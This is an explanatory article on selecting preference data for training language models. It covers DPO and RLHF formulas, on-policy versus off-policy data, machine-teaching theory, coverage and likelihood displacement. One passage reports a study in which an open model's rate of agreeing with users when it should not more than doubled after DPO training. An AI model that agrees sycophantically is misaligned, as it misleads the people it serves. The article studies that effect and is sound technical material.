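# Choosing Preference Data That Suits the Model Being Trained

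## What a preference example is and what it means for a model to absorb it

Preference data is training material for language models. Each example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model has judged to be better. The better response is called *chosen* and the worse one *rejected*. Developers use these pairs late in training, once a model can follow instructions, to shift it towards more helpful, accurate or safe answers. Many public collections contain responses from a mixture of other models, so developers often train a model on text it would rarely write itself. The model being trained is called the target model, and a collection that improves one target model can fail to improve another.

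Lambert gives a simple preference pair in *Lecture 2* of a course on learning from human feedback. The prompt is a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. The chosen response attributes the color to Rayleigh scattering, in which air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The rejected response mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff", and concludes that it is basically just physics.

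Suppose two models are each given this prompt many times. The first sometimes writes the crisp sentence and sometimes the woolly one. The second almost always writes a page of bullet points under a heading, and hardly ever a single sentence of either kind. The pair seems more likely to teach the first model, because it selects between two things that model already does. But it might also teach the second, which has more to learn and would be shown something new. The training formulas only partly settle which model the pair can teach.

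### Imitation, scoring and reinforcement

The simplest use of a good response is to imitate it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to lower

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes exactly $y$ in reply to $x$. (The $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement-learning word for whatever picks the actions. In formulas, the policy is the target model.) Developers usually compute this loss on the response only and leave out the prompt, so the model learns to answer and not to ask. For the sky example, SFT would use the Rayleigh sentence and discard the other one, and with it all information about what makes an answer worse. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, fine-tuned several models on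 chosen responses alone and saw no significant rise in how often the models gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one.

To use the comparison itself, developers can train a reward model, a separate model that gives each response a score $r(x,y)$ standing for human preference. Nobody has to supply the scores by hand. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links scores to comparisons:

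$$P = \sigma(s_w - s_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $P$ is the probability that a judge prefers the chosen response $y_w$ (the winner) to the rejected response $y_l$ (the loser), and $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores that $r$ gives them. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score does not change $P$. Developers fit the reward model by lowering $-\log P$ over a large set of pairs. Lambert describes the formula as a useful approximation, but it cannot represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* that the standard methods inherit this limit.

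Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then puts the reward model to work. The target model writes its own responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts probability towards the high scorers. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the target model, taken before this stage begins. The second term measures how far the target model has drifted from that copy, and the constant $\beta$ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Without this penalty, training can push the target model to produce strange text that the reward model overrates.

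### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to pursue the same objective with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), appeared in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It starts from the fact that the maximization above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

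where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

So the reward of a response is, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, a measure of how much the model has raised that response above its starting probability. Both responses in a pair share the prompt. When Bradley-Terry takes the difference of their rewards, the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the implicit reward margin,

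$$z = \beta\,\big[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)\big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\rho(y)$ is the ratio of a response's present probability to its starting one. The DPO loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(z)$. Training lowers the loss by making $z$ larger.

The gradient tells us how hard each pair pulls on the parameters. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ with respect to $z$ is $-(1-\sigma(z))$, which equals $-\sigma(-z)$. The reference model is frozen and contributes nothing, so the chain rule gives

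$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,\big[g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big], \qquad g(y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The bracket gives the direction of the update, which pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The factor $\sigma(-z)$ weights the update. Under Bradley-Terry, $\sigma(z)$ is the probability that the model's implicit rewards assign to the labelled order, so $\sigma(-z)$ is the model's current probability of ranking the pair wrongly. The weight is 0.88 at $z=-2$ and 0.12 at $z=2$, so a pair has less effect on training as the model learns it.

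That fading may come too early. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the weight near a target level. For a Llama3-8B model this raised the length-controlled win rate from 19.2% under ordinary DPO to 22.7%. (The figure is the share of comparisons a model wins on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2, corrected for the judge's liking for long answers.)

### The first step, for both models

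Before the first update, the target model and the reference model are the same, so both ratios in the margin equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and $z=0$. The loss is $-\log 0.5 = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$, and the weight is 0.5. This holds for every pair and any target model, however likely or unlikely the responses are under that model. In the iterative variant that Tsai and colleagues study, the reference resets to the latest model at each round, so all pairs again have equal weights at the start of each round.

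They also last for a while. Qu and colleagues tracked the product $\sigma(z)\sigma(-z)$, which peaks at 0.25 when $z=0$. It averaged 0.24993 over the first 83 steps of a DPO run, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.49, and 0.23724 over the later steps, which corresponds to a weight near 0.39. Their method uses margins averaged over a batch, so individual pairs may well have spread out more.

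Suppose the sky model that writes both kinds of sentence assigns the chosen response a log-probability of −14 and the rejected one −12, while the bullet-point model assigns them −92 and −90. Suppose also that $\beta$ is 0.1, a common setting, and that training shifts the gap by 10 log units in favour of the chosen response in each model. Then, for both models, $z=1$, the loss has dropped to 0.313 and the weight to 0.27, and the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have risen about 22,000-fold.

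In the model that writes both sentences, the change would be visible in its outputs. The vague answer used to be about seven times as likely as the crisp one, and now the crisp one is about 3,000 times as likely as the vague one. In the bullet-point model, suppose the chosen response gained 7 units of log-probability and the rejected one lost 3. The chosen response is now at −85, which is still so unlikely that nobody will ever sample it. The two loss curves would look the same, because DPO's loss depends only on probability ratios to the reference model, not on absolute probabilities.

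The bullet-point model may still have learned something, because all its responses depend on the same parameters. An update that favours one short answer may also favour other short answers that are closer to what the model writes. Experiments are needed to tell whether this happens and whether the effect is useful.

### On-policy and off-policy

The two sky models differ mostly in how close their data is to the model's own output. The terms for this are on-policy and off-policy, which writers use rather loosely. In reinforcement learning, data is on-policy if it comes from the most recent version of the policy, the one about to be updated. Preference data seldom meets that standard. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) also counts pairs from a recent checkpoint as on-policy. That broader definition is sensible here, so on-policy data means responses sampled from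 the target model itself or a very recent version of it. Off-policy data is everything else, whether written by other models, people or a much older version of the target model.

Some writers use "on-policy" even more loosely. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes a "softer" use of the term for data from the current family of models, on the grounds that related models write similarly. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for refining language models, calls a dataset "strictly on-policy" when one response in each pair comes from the model about to be tuned and the other from a different model. By the definition above, half of those responses are off-policy. Comparing two studies of on-policy data therefore requires knowing which definition each one uses.

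Whether a text is on-policy also depends on which model is being trained. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, uses responses from aya-3B as on-policy data for aya-3B and as off-policy data for EuroLLM-9B.

RLHF generates on-policy data during training, so the reward acts on what the model actually writes. *Rufus-Air* (2026), another open recipe, chose RLHF over DPO for this reason. DPO on a fixed dataset does not guarantee that the model trains on its own responses. The derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization* assumes that the pairs came from the reference model. When they did not, the paper recommends running SFT on the chosen responses first, which brings the reference model closer to the data. *WildTrace* (2026) describes current recipes as typically combining SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

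### Three meanings of "absorb"

A claim that a model has absorbed its preference data may be about the pairs, the model's answers, or its behaviour in general. Evidence for one kind of claim is often weak evidence for the others.

The narrowest meaning is *fitting*, in which the implicit reward margin on the pair rises and the loss falls. Developers can see both in the training log. A positive margin means only that the chosen response has become more likely relative to the rejected one since training began, and it may still be the less likely of the two. Chen and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. The loss fell steadily and the margins grew, but at the lowest validation loss, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it had initially ranked wrongly by raw probability.

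Their theorem explains why. If the rejected response starts $c$ log units ahead, the order flips only when the loss on that pair falls to $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss must fall to 0.598 for a lead of 2 units, as in the sky example, and to 0.127 for a lead of 20, which is very low for a single pair.

In a stronger sense, which we can call *changed answers*, a model absorbs an example when the responses it samples move in the intended direction. This usually matters more to whoever deploys the model, and fitting does not ensure it. In the Pythia runs, the share of pairs ranked correctly and the win rate against a baseline rose together early on. Later the win rate declined while the ranking kept improving and the test loss kept falling. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) reports that the margin can be large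 even when the correct chosen response has become less likely than it was before training.

The most demanding meaning is *clean transfer*, in which the change carries over to new situations and does no damage elsewhere. The same work on tool-calling agents has a small example of failure. When one version of a model was trained without a prompt component called ToolGraph and then deployed with it, average reward fell from 0.349 to 0.296.

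Damage elsewhere can be harder to spot because nobody may be looking for it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) follows the open model Olmo 3 7B through its training stages and measures how often the model agrees with users when it should not. That rate more than doubled after the DPO stage and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. The rate was lower when a GPT model had judged the preference pairs than when a large model's response was simply preferred to a small model's.

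### The choices that remain

DPO initially gives every preference pair the same weight, so anyone who wants the data to suit a particular model has to select the pairs when preparing it. That includes choosing whose responses to use. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared one round of DPO on each of two models using either the model's own responses or a fixed public set. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate rose by 9.5 points with its own responses and 3.1 with the public ones. Zephyr-7B, a model at an earlier stage of training, gained 5.6 points with its own responses and 12.7 with the public ones.

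The value of a response also depends on the training method. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that more SFT on reasoning text from a stronger model, Qwen3 32B, made its model worse. The same kind of text became useful again when it was paired with worse responses and used for DPO.

The developer also has to decide which pairs to keep and in what order to present them, since some may be too hard for the target model to learn from and others may have nothing left to teach it. A person or an automated scorer has to judge which response is better, and the target model may not be able to learn from a scorer's judgements even when they are accurate. Finally, the developer has to choose tests, and should know which sense of "absorb" each one measures. Held-out pairs can measure fitting, but detecting a change in behaviour requires sampled answers, and finding out how far that change extends requires prompts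 unlike the training data.

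## Machine teaching: the theory of choosing data for a known learner

Machine teaching is the inverse of machine learning, which starts with data and searches for a good model. The teacher already knows the target model and how the learner turns data into a model, and searches for the data that will produce the target with the least effort. In *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) compare this to sending a coded message, in which the target model is the message, the dataset is the codeword, and the learning algorithm is a decoder that the sender cannot alter.

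In machine teaching, the teacher already has the model that the learner should acquire. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a geologist who can classify rocks but cannot transfer that skill directly into a student's head, and so has to choose which rocks to show. A developer who recognizes good answers but cannot write them into a model's weights is in much the same position. The teacher can be a person or a program. The learners studied are mostly far simpler than language models, and some have a single adjustable number, so researchers can calculate exactly how the best data changes with the learner.

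### The two-level problem

In its general form, the teacher solves

$$\min_{D}\; \text{Risk}(\hat\theta) + c\cdot\text{Cost}(D) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat\theta = \text{Learn}(D).$$

Here $D$ is the dataset and $\hat\theta$ is the model the learner trains on it. The risk measures how far that model falls short of what the teacher wanted, for instance its squared distance from a target $\theta^*$. The cost is often the number of examples, and $c$ sets how much weight it gets. The inner level is ordinary training, and the outer level is a search over datasets. A common variant fixes a budget and minimizes the risk within it, which is closer to what developers do with preference data.

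Zhu and colleagues use a regression example to show how much the choice of teaching data depends on the learner. Suppose the learner fits a line $y=\theta x$ and the teacher wants $\theta=1$. If the learner uses ordinary least squares, the single point $(1,1)$ is enough. Ridge regression adds a penalty, of strength $\lambda$, that shrinks the estimate towards zero. Given one point $(x,y)$, it learns $xy/(x^2+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=1$, it learns 0.5 from $(1,1)$, so the teacher needs a point off the target line, such as $(1,2)$. But a ridge learner with $\lambda=2$ would learn 2/3 from that point, and the least-squares learner would learn 2.

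### How small a dataset can be

A simple example is a learner that has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1. Numbers below the cut-off are labelled "no" and the rest are labelled "yes". The learner picks any cut-off that fits the examples it has seen. With $n$ random examples, the gaps between neighbouring numbers average about $1/n$, and the true cut-off could lie anywhere in the gap where the labels change. Getting the error down to $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $1/\varepsilon$ examples. A learner that can choose numbers and ask for their labels can halve the interval containing the cut-off with each question, so it needs about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ questions. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs only two examples, one on each side and no more than $\varepsilon$ apart. For an error of 0.001, the learner needs about 1,000 random examples, 10 questions or 2 taught examples.

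Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns gave this kind of count a formal definition in 1995. The teaching dimension of a target $h^*$ within a set of hypotheses $H$ is the size of the smallest set of correctly labelled examples that rules out everything else:

$$\mathrm{TD}(h^*,H) = \min_{Z} |Z| \quad \text{subject to} \quad H(Z)=\{h^*\},$$

where $H(Z)$ contains the hypotheses that agree with every example in $Z$. (The cut-off example is an approximate version, since it tolerates an error of $\varepsilon$.)

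Preference pairs fit this definition if the hypotheses are rankings. Suppose a learner has to find the correct ranking of ten responses, out of 3.6 million possible rankings, and each example states which of two responses is better. The teacher needs only nine pairs, each made up of two neighbours in the ranking. It cannot leave any of them out, because swapping two neighbours changes only the comparison between them. A learner that asks its own questions needs at least 22 in the worst case, and it takes about 127 random pairs, on average, to include all nine. However, the nine pairs are also the closest calls, so they are the ones that real judges are most likely to get wrong.

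The number of examples needed can stay small even for complicated targets. A support vector machine is a classifier that places a flat boundary as far as possible from both classes. Zhu and colleagues describe how it needs only two examples, in any number of dimensions, if they sit symmetrically on either side of the intended boundary. A learner that estimates a $d$-dimensional bell curve from the mean and covariance of its data needs $d+1$ examples.

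A teacher who can only pick from existing data also has a large advantage. *Teacher Improves Learning by Selecting a Training Subset* (Ma, Nowak and colleagues, 2018) studies a learner that puts its cut-off halfway between the innermost "no" and "yes" examples. Trained on all $n$ random examples, the learner has an error of order $1/n$. If the teacher keeps only the pair that lies most symmetrically around the true cut-off, the error drops to order $1/n^2$. Discarding correct data can therefore help, but the teacher uses the true cut-off to choose the pair, so the selection gives the learner information that a filter without knowledge of the target could not provide.

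*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to comparisons. Its learner infers a reward that is a weighted sum of features, and each comparison between two paths through a small grid world rules out the weights that would rank those paths wrongly. With a budget of five examples, demonstrations of good behaviour narrowed the possible weights more than comparisons did, because each demonstration implies that one path is better than many others. With unlimited examples, comparisons narrowed them the most.

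Larian and colleagues also compared random teaching with a greedy teacher, which repeatedly picks the example that adds the most new constraints. On 6×6 grids that the learner had not seen, only greedy teaching led to optimal behaviour. In a second world, where contact with lava mattered most, many random comparisons were useless because the two paths seldom differed in how much they touched it. Preference data could easily have the same problem, for instance if a developer wants to teach accuracy but the two responses in most pairs are equally accurate.

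### Choosing the next example

The learners above take in a whole dataset at once, but a language model learns through many small updates. An example that helps at one point may be useless or harmful at another. In *Iterative Machine Teaching*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017) worked out which example a teacher should show next.

Let $w$ be the learner's current parameters, $w^*$ the goal, $\eta$ the learning rate and $g$ the gradient of the loss on the example shown. (This $w$ has nothing to do with the subscript in $y_w$.) One step of gradient descent moves the learner to $w-\eta g$. Expanding the squared distance to the goal gives

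$$\|w-\eta g-w^*\|^2 = \|w-w^*\|^2 + \eta^2\|g\|^2 - 2\eta\langle w-w^*,\, g\rangle.$$

Liu and colleagues call $\|g\|^2$ the difficulty of the example and $\langle w-w^*, g\rangle$ its usefulness. Difficulty measures how big a step the example causes, which depends only on the learner and the example. Usefulness measures how well that step points towards the goal. The teacher picks the example with the lowest value of $\eta^2\|g\|^2 - 2\eta\langle w-w^*, g\rangle$.

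We can try this on a preference learner with one parameter, $w$. It scores a response by multiplying $w$ by a single feature, such as conciseness, and $d$ is the chosen response's feature value minus the rejected one's. The Bradley-Terry loss is $-\log\sigma(wd)$, and its gradient is $-d\,\sigma(-wd)$. If the learner starts at $w=0$ and the goal is $w^*=1$, the initial gradient is $g=-d/2$, the difficulty is $d^2/4$, the usefulness is $d/2$, and one gradient step moves $w$ to $\eta d/2$.

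| Learning rate $\eta$ | Feature difference $d$ | New $w$ | Squared distance to goal (was 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.77 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 9 |

With a learning rate of 0.25, the pair with $d=8$ moves the learner exactly to the goal. With a learning rate of 1, the same pair overshoots and leaves the learner three times as far from the goal as it was before. Every correctly labelled pair pushes $w$ up, so the teacher could only bring it back down by showing a pair with its labels reversed.

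The best pair also changes during training. Suppose $w$ has reached 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.25. The pair with $d=8$ now moves $w$ by only 0.0015, because the learner already ranks it correctly with near certainty. The most helpful pair has $d\approx1.4$ and takes $w$ to 0.977.

Liu and colleagues found a similar shift in their experiments. For a logistic classifier whose examples all have length 1, difficulty is the squared probability of predicting the wrong label. Gradients tend to be large early on, so the difficulty term dominates and the teacher favours easy examples. As gradients shrink, usefulness matters more and the teacher tends to pick harder examples. When they taught a classifier to distinguish handwritten digits, the teacher's choices went from easy to hard, as in curriculum learning, where the training order is deliberate. On synthetic data, the learner improved more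 slowly when it saw the teacher's selected examples in random order.

Their strongest theorem applies to a teacher who can construct any example up to a certain size. For suitable losses, the number of examples this teacher needs to get within $\varepsilon$ of the goal grows only as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. A teacher limited to an existing pool may need more examples, and the pool must have enough variety.

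Liu and colleagues also designed a "surrogate" teacher that observes only the learner's outputs, not $w$. It replaces usefulness with a lower bound, the learner's loss on the example minus the ideal model's loss. By this measure, an example is worth showing if the learner does badly on it and a good model would do well. An example that even a good model gets wrong scores poorly.

The bound can be very loose, though. In the one-parameter case, with $\eta=0.25$ and $d=8$, the true usefulness is 4 and the bound is 0.69. The surrogate teacher, which cannot see the learner's parameters, is too cautious in this example. It would calculate that the perfect pair does harm and would instead choose a pair with $d\approx2$, which covers only a quarter of the distance to the goal.

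### When it helps to watch the learner

Chen, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching*, compared an adaptive teacher, which sees the learner's current hypothesis before choosing each example, with a teacher that fixes the whole sequence in advance. If the learner follows gradient descent with no randomness and the teacher knows its starting point, the two do equally well, because the teacher can predict every update. The adaptive teacher also has no advantage when the learner chooses at random, or by a fixed ranking, among the hypotheses that the examples haven't ruled out.

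Watching the learner helps only if its next hypothesis depends on its current one and ties leave the teacher unsure which hypothesis comes next. Chen and colleagues studied this with a task in which the learner looks for one or two hidden rectangles on a grid and tends to make small edits to its current guess. The hard case is a learner that starts with two rectangles when the answer is one. An adaptive teacher first gets the learner to drop the extra rectangle and then to adjust the other. A teacher with a fixed sequence may need many more examples, and the gap widens as the initial rectangles get bigger. In a study with 200 people, adaptive teaching had a large advantage in this case but hardly any when the answer was two rectangles.

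For language models, the case for adaptive teaching depends more on the teacher's inability to predict the result of training than on randomness in the learner. Training is roughly deterministic once the developer fixes the random seed and the order of the data, but the only reliable way to predict where a training run will end up is to run it. Checking the target model partway through takes much less compute than simulating it.

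A teacher can also find out what kind of learner it has by observing it. Suppose the teacher knows that the learner uses ridge regression but doesn't know the value of $\lambda$. The teacher shows the learner the point $(1,2)$ and asks for a prediction at $x=1$. If the answer is 2/3, then $2/(1+\lambda)=2/3$, so $\lambda=2$. Showing $(1,2)$ again brings the learner to the target value, because refitting on both copies gives $4/(2+2)=1$. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that teachers with an imperfect picture of the learner generally correct it by observing or probing the learner.

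### One dataset for several learners

Public preference datasets are used to train many different models. Zhu and colleagues point out that perfect teaching is generally impossible with multiple learners, even if the teacher knows every learner's algorithm, and suggest minimizing either the average risk or the risk of the worst-off learner. *Iterative Classroom Teaching* (2018) credits Zhu, Liu and Lopes with a method for constructing the smallest training set for a class of learners under the worst-case criterion.

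The ridge learners illustrate such a compromise. With $x=1$, the learner with $\lambda=1$ needs $y=2$ and the one with $\lambda=2$ needs $y=3$. Choosing $y=2.4$ minimizes the larger of their two errors. They then learn weights of 1.2 and 0.8, each off by 0.2. Using more data also works, since a hundred copies of the untailored point $(1,1)$ bring them to 0.990 and 0.980. This suggests that fitting the data to the learner matters most when examples are few, at least if the differences between learners fade as data accumulates.

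Some differences persist. In *Learner-aware Teaching*, Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) taught learners that infer a reward from demonstrations but have constraints of their own. These constraints, which they call "preferences", are unrelated to preference pairs. The learners move around a grid with objects worth 1.0, 0.9 or 0.2 points. An ordinary teacher demonstrates the best policy, which is to go to the nearest 1.0-point object and stay there. Some learners have a penalty for going near certain cells, several of which surround the most valuable objects.

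A learner with no constraints earned an average reward of 7.99 from the ordinary teacher and 8.00 from a learner-aware teacher, which took constraints into account. With the mildest constraints, the ordinary teacher's average fell to 0.01, while the learner-aware teacher still achieved 7.20 by demonstrating behaviour that the learner could copy. With the most restrictive constraints, the averages were 0.00 and 1.30. More demonstrations of the best policy would not have closed the gap, because the learner could not follow them.

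The experiment shows that the best response in absolute terms can be a poor one to teach with. Training a small language model on responses from a much stronger one is similar, but the analogy is incomplete because a language model has no explicit list of forbidden behaviours, and training can extend what it is able to do.

Tschiatschek and colleagues also tested teachers that did not know the learner's constraints. Without feedback, these teachers can generally do no better than an ordinary teacher. A teacher that could see what the learner did after each round and adjust its demonstrations did nearly as well as one with full knowledge.

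### What carries over to language models

Finding the smallest teaching set is NP-hard even for simple learners, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that always finds the best answer. The problem includes, as a special case, the set-cover problem, which is to choose the fewest sets that together contain every item. Here the items are wrong hypotheses, and each example covers the ones it rules out. Greedy selection finds a teaching set that is larger than the smallest one by at most a logarithmic factor. If the order of examples matters too, there are many more possibilities to search. A pool of 1,000 examples and 100 updates gives $10^{300}$ possible sequences. If the learner is a language model, scoring a single candidate dataset takes a training run.

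A developer also has no $w^*$, because nobody knows the weights of the ideal model and more than one set of weights would be ideal. Brown and Niekum (2019) faced a mild form of this problem in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Infinitely many rewards explain the same behaviour, so they aimed for any reward that leads to good behaviour. The ambiguity is far greater in neural networks, where very different weights can produce the same outputs. Even if a developer had one particular $w^*$, distance to it would be a poor measure of progress.

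The learner's state is hard to know too. The developer of an open model can inspect every weight but cannot tell from the weights what the model has learned or how the next update will change its answers. *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017) notes that the teacher in the original iterative framework knows almost everything about the learner, and presents its own method as only a step towards removing that requirement. In *Distribution Matching for Machine Teaching*, Cao and Tsang (2021) consider the standard formulation generally ineffective when the teacher has no information about the learner's parameters, and mention large neural networks as a case where the parameter space is too big to estimate. They instead select data that represents the full collection well, which removes the need to model the learner but means the data is not tailored to it.

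Even so, the split into difficulty and usefulness holds exactly for any plain gradient step, whatever the model or loss. For DPO, the difficulty of a pair is $\beta^2\sigma(-z)^2\|b\|^2$, where $b$ is the bracketed term in the gradient that sets the direction of the update. The weight $\sigma(-z)$ starts out equal for all pairs, but $b$ can differ enormously between them, and so can the size of the step. Common optimizers rescale gradients and average them over batches, which changes the numbers but doesn't remove the distinction between how far an update moves the model and whether it moves it in the right direction. Any measure of difficulty that uses only the model and the pair leaves out whether the direction is right.

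A developer can approximate usefulness without knowing the target parameters $w^*$. Zhu and colleagues allow the teacher to define risk as the error on an evaluation set instead. If $g_{\text{eval}}$ is the gradient of the loss on a trusted evaluation set, a small gradient step of size $\eta$ on a training pair with gradient $g$ lowers that loss by about $\eta\langle g_{\text{eval}}, g\rangle$. A pair is therefore more useful the more its gradient agrees with the evaluation gradient. The estimate is only as good as the evaluation set, and it covers only a single training step.

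The theory suggests that developers should measure a pair's difficulty on the target model and repeat the measurement as training goes on. They should also distrust a finding that a pair is "too hard" if it comes from a single learning rate, since the same pair in the table above was perfect at one rate and harmful at another. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) proved that for a simplified DPO learner, the number of pairs needed grows with the squared distance between the parameters of the reference model and the desired model. A large change in behaviour may therefore need much more data than a small one, though the proof does not cover neural networks.

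Using two examples instead of 1,000, or getting errors of $1/n^2$ instead of $1/n$, requires a teacher who knows the answer exactly and a learner with a simple, known rule, so these results can't predict how far a preference dataset can be shrunk. Moving from easy examples to hard ones is a more plausible guide, but that result comes from linear models with convex losses. For the one-parameter learner, whether this order works depends on the definition of "hard". The best first pair had the larger gradient, which makes it the harder one by Liu and colleagues' definition, but most people would call it the easy pair because its two responses differ so clearly.

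## Why examples from other models can fail to teach

A preference pair compares two responses, but training on it changes the probability of every response the model could give, because those probabilities depend on the same parameters and have to add up to one. When another model wrote the pair, the data may contain none of the responses that the target model actually gives, and DPO then doesn't directly constrain their probabilities.

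### Coverage

Coverage is how well the responses in a dataset include those that a good final model would give. Its simplest measure, the coverage coefficient, is a ratio of probabilities:

$$C = \max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the ideal policy that training aims for, and $\mu$ is the source of the data, which may be the target model or another one. If the ideal policy gives a particular answer half the time and the source gives it once in 1,000 responses, $C$ is at least 500.

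A dataset full of good answers can still have poor coverage. The ideal policy in DPO is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. It therefore keeps many of the target model's habits, and the data has to cover those too. Suppose the ideal version of the bullet-point model from the sky example would still write a bulleted page half the time. If such pages make up one in 10,000 responses in a dataset from terser models, $C$ is at least 5,000 (treating all bulleted pages as one response), however good the other responses are.

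In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) used this ratio to show how DPO and RLHF differ. They proved that DPO needs data that covers every policy training could produce, while for RLHF it is enough to cover the policies near the reference model. This is because RLHF penalizes drift on fresh samples from the model, while DPO measures drift only on the responses in the dataset. In their counterexample, the data contains two of three possible responses. A policy can match the true rewards of those two almost exactly and still sometimes give the third, which the reference model never gives and which may be terrible.

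Song and colleagues then added a penalty to DPO for drifting from the reference model. The penalty is computed on fresh samples and requires no new labels. For a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on a summarization task, the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and the divergence from the reference model fell from 69 to 49.

Poor coverage also makes learning slower. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) proved in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that with $n$ pairs from a fixed source, no method can shrink its worst-case error faster than the order of $\sqrt{C/n}$. Ignoring constants, if $C=500$, an error of 0.1 requires about 50,000 pairs and an error of 0.01 requires about 5 million. Their proof uses pairs from the initial model, but they note that if a different language model wrote the data, that model's coverage replaces $C$.

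Sampling each batch from the current model avoids much of this need for extra data. The first batch moves the model towards the ideal policy, which reduces the ratio between the two and makes the next batch more informative. The error shrinks by at least a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor that depends on the batch size but not on $C$. Learning from fixed data takes on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs to reach an error of $\varepsilon$. Fresh sampling takes about $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ or $R^2/\varepsilon^2$, whichever is larger, where $R$ limits how far the parameters can move. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the factor multiplying $C$ is 10,000 for fixed data and less than 10 for fresh samples, provided $R$ is below about 200.

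The theorem assumes a linear softmax model, in which training multiplies each response's initial probability by $e^{\theta\cdot\phi}$. Training adjusts only the weights $\theta$, not the features $\phi$ that describe the response. Kim and colleagues also assume that some setting of the weights gives the ideal policy and that the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. They measure coverage by how much the features vary, which gives a value no larger than the probability ratio and sometimes far smaller. In real language models, the features also change during training, so the theorem is more useful for explaining why fixed data runs out than for predicting how many pairs a developer needs.

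Experiments by Kim and colleagues are consistent with this. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a length-controlled win rate of 32.0%, which rose to 41.3% after three passes over fixed data, or to 45.4% after three rounds of fresh sampling. In a summarization test, the fixed data consisted of the model's own first-round samples, yet performance still levelled off early and then got worse. A model's own responses can apparently become less useful for training as the model changes, but this test provides little evidence about data that a different model wrote.

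### When both responses become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall even when both responses become less likely. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and training lowers the chosen response's log-probability by 2 and the rejected one's by 12. The margin is $0.1\times(-2+12)=1$, and the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.313. The bullet-point model had the same drop in loss, but its chosen response gained 7 units while the rejected one lost 3. Here, the chosen response is $e^{-2}\approx0.14$ times as likely as before, and the probability lost by the two responses has gone to responses outside the pair.

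Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They consider it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

Sometimes the probability of the chosen response should fall. In an example adapted from Song and colleagues, a model can give only a long, medium or short answer, each with probability one third. The model scores answers on a single scale of length, and the data contains one pair, in which the medium answer is chosen over the long one. If training raises the log-probability of the medium answer by 2 relative to the long one, it also raises that of the short answer by 2 relative to the medium one. The probabilities become 0.016 for the long answer, 0.117 for the medium and 0.867 for the short. The chosen answer loses about two thirds of its probability,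 which is the right outcome if short answers are best. In a simulation without shared features, where training on one response gave no information about another, Song and colleagues found that DPO could increase the probability of unseen responses whether they were good or bad.

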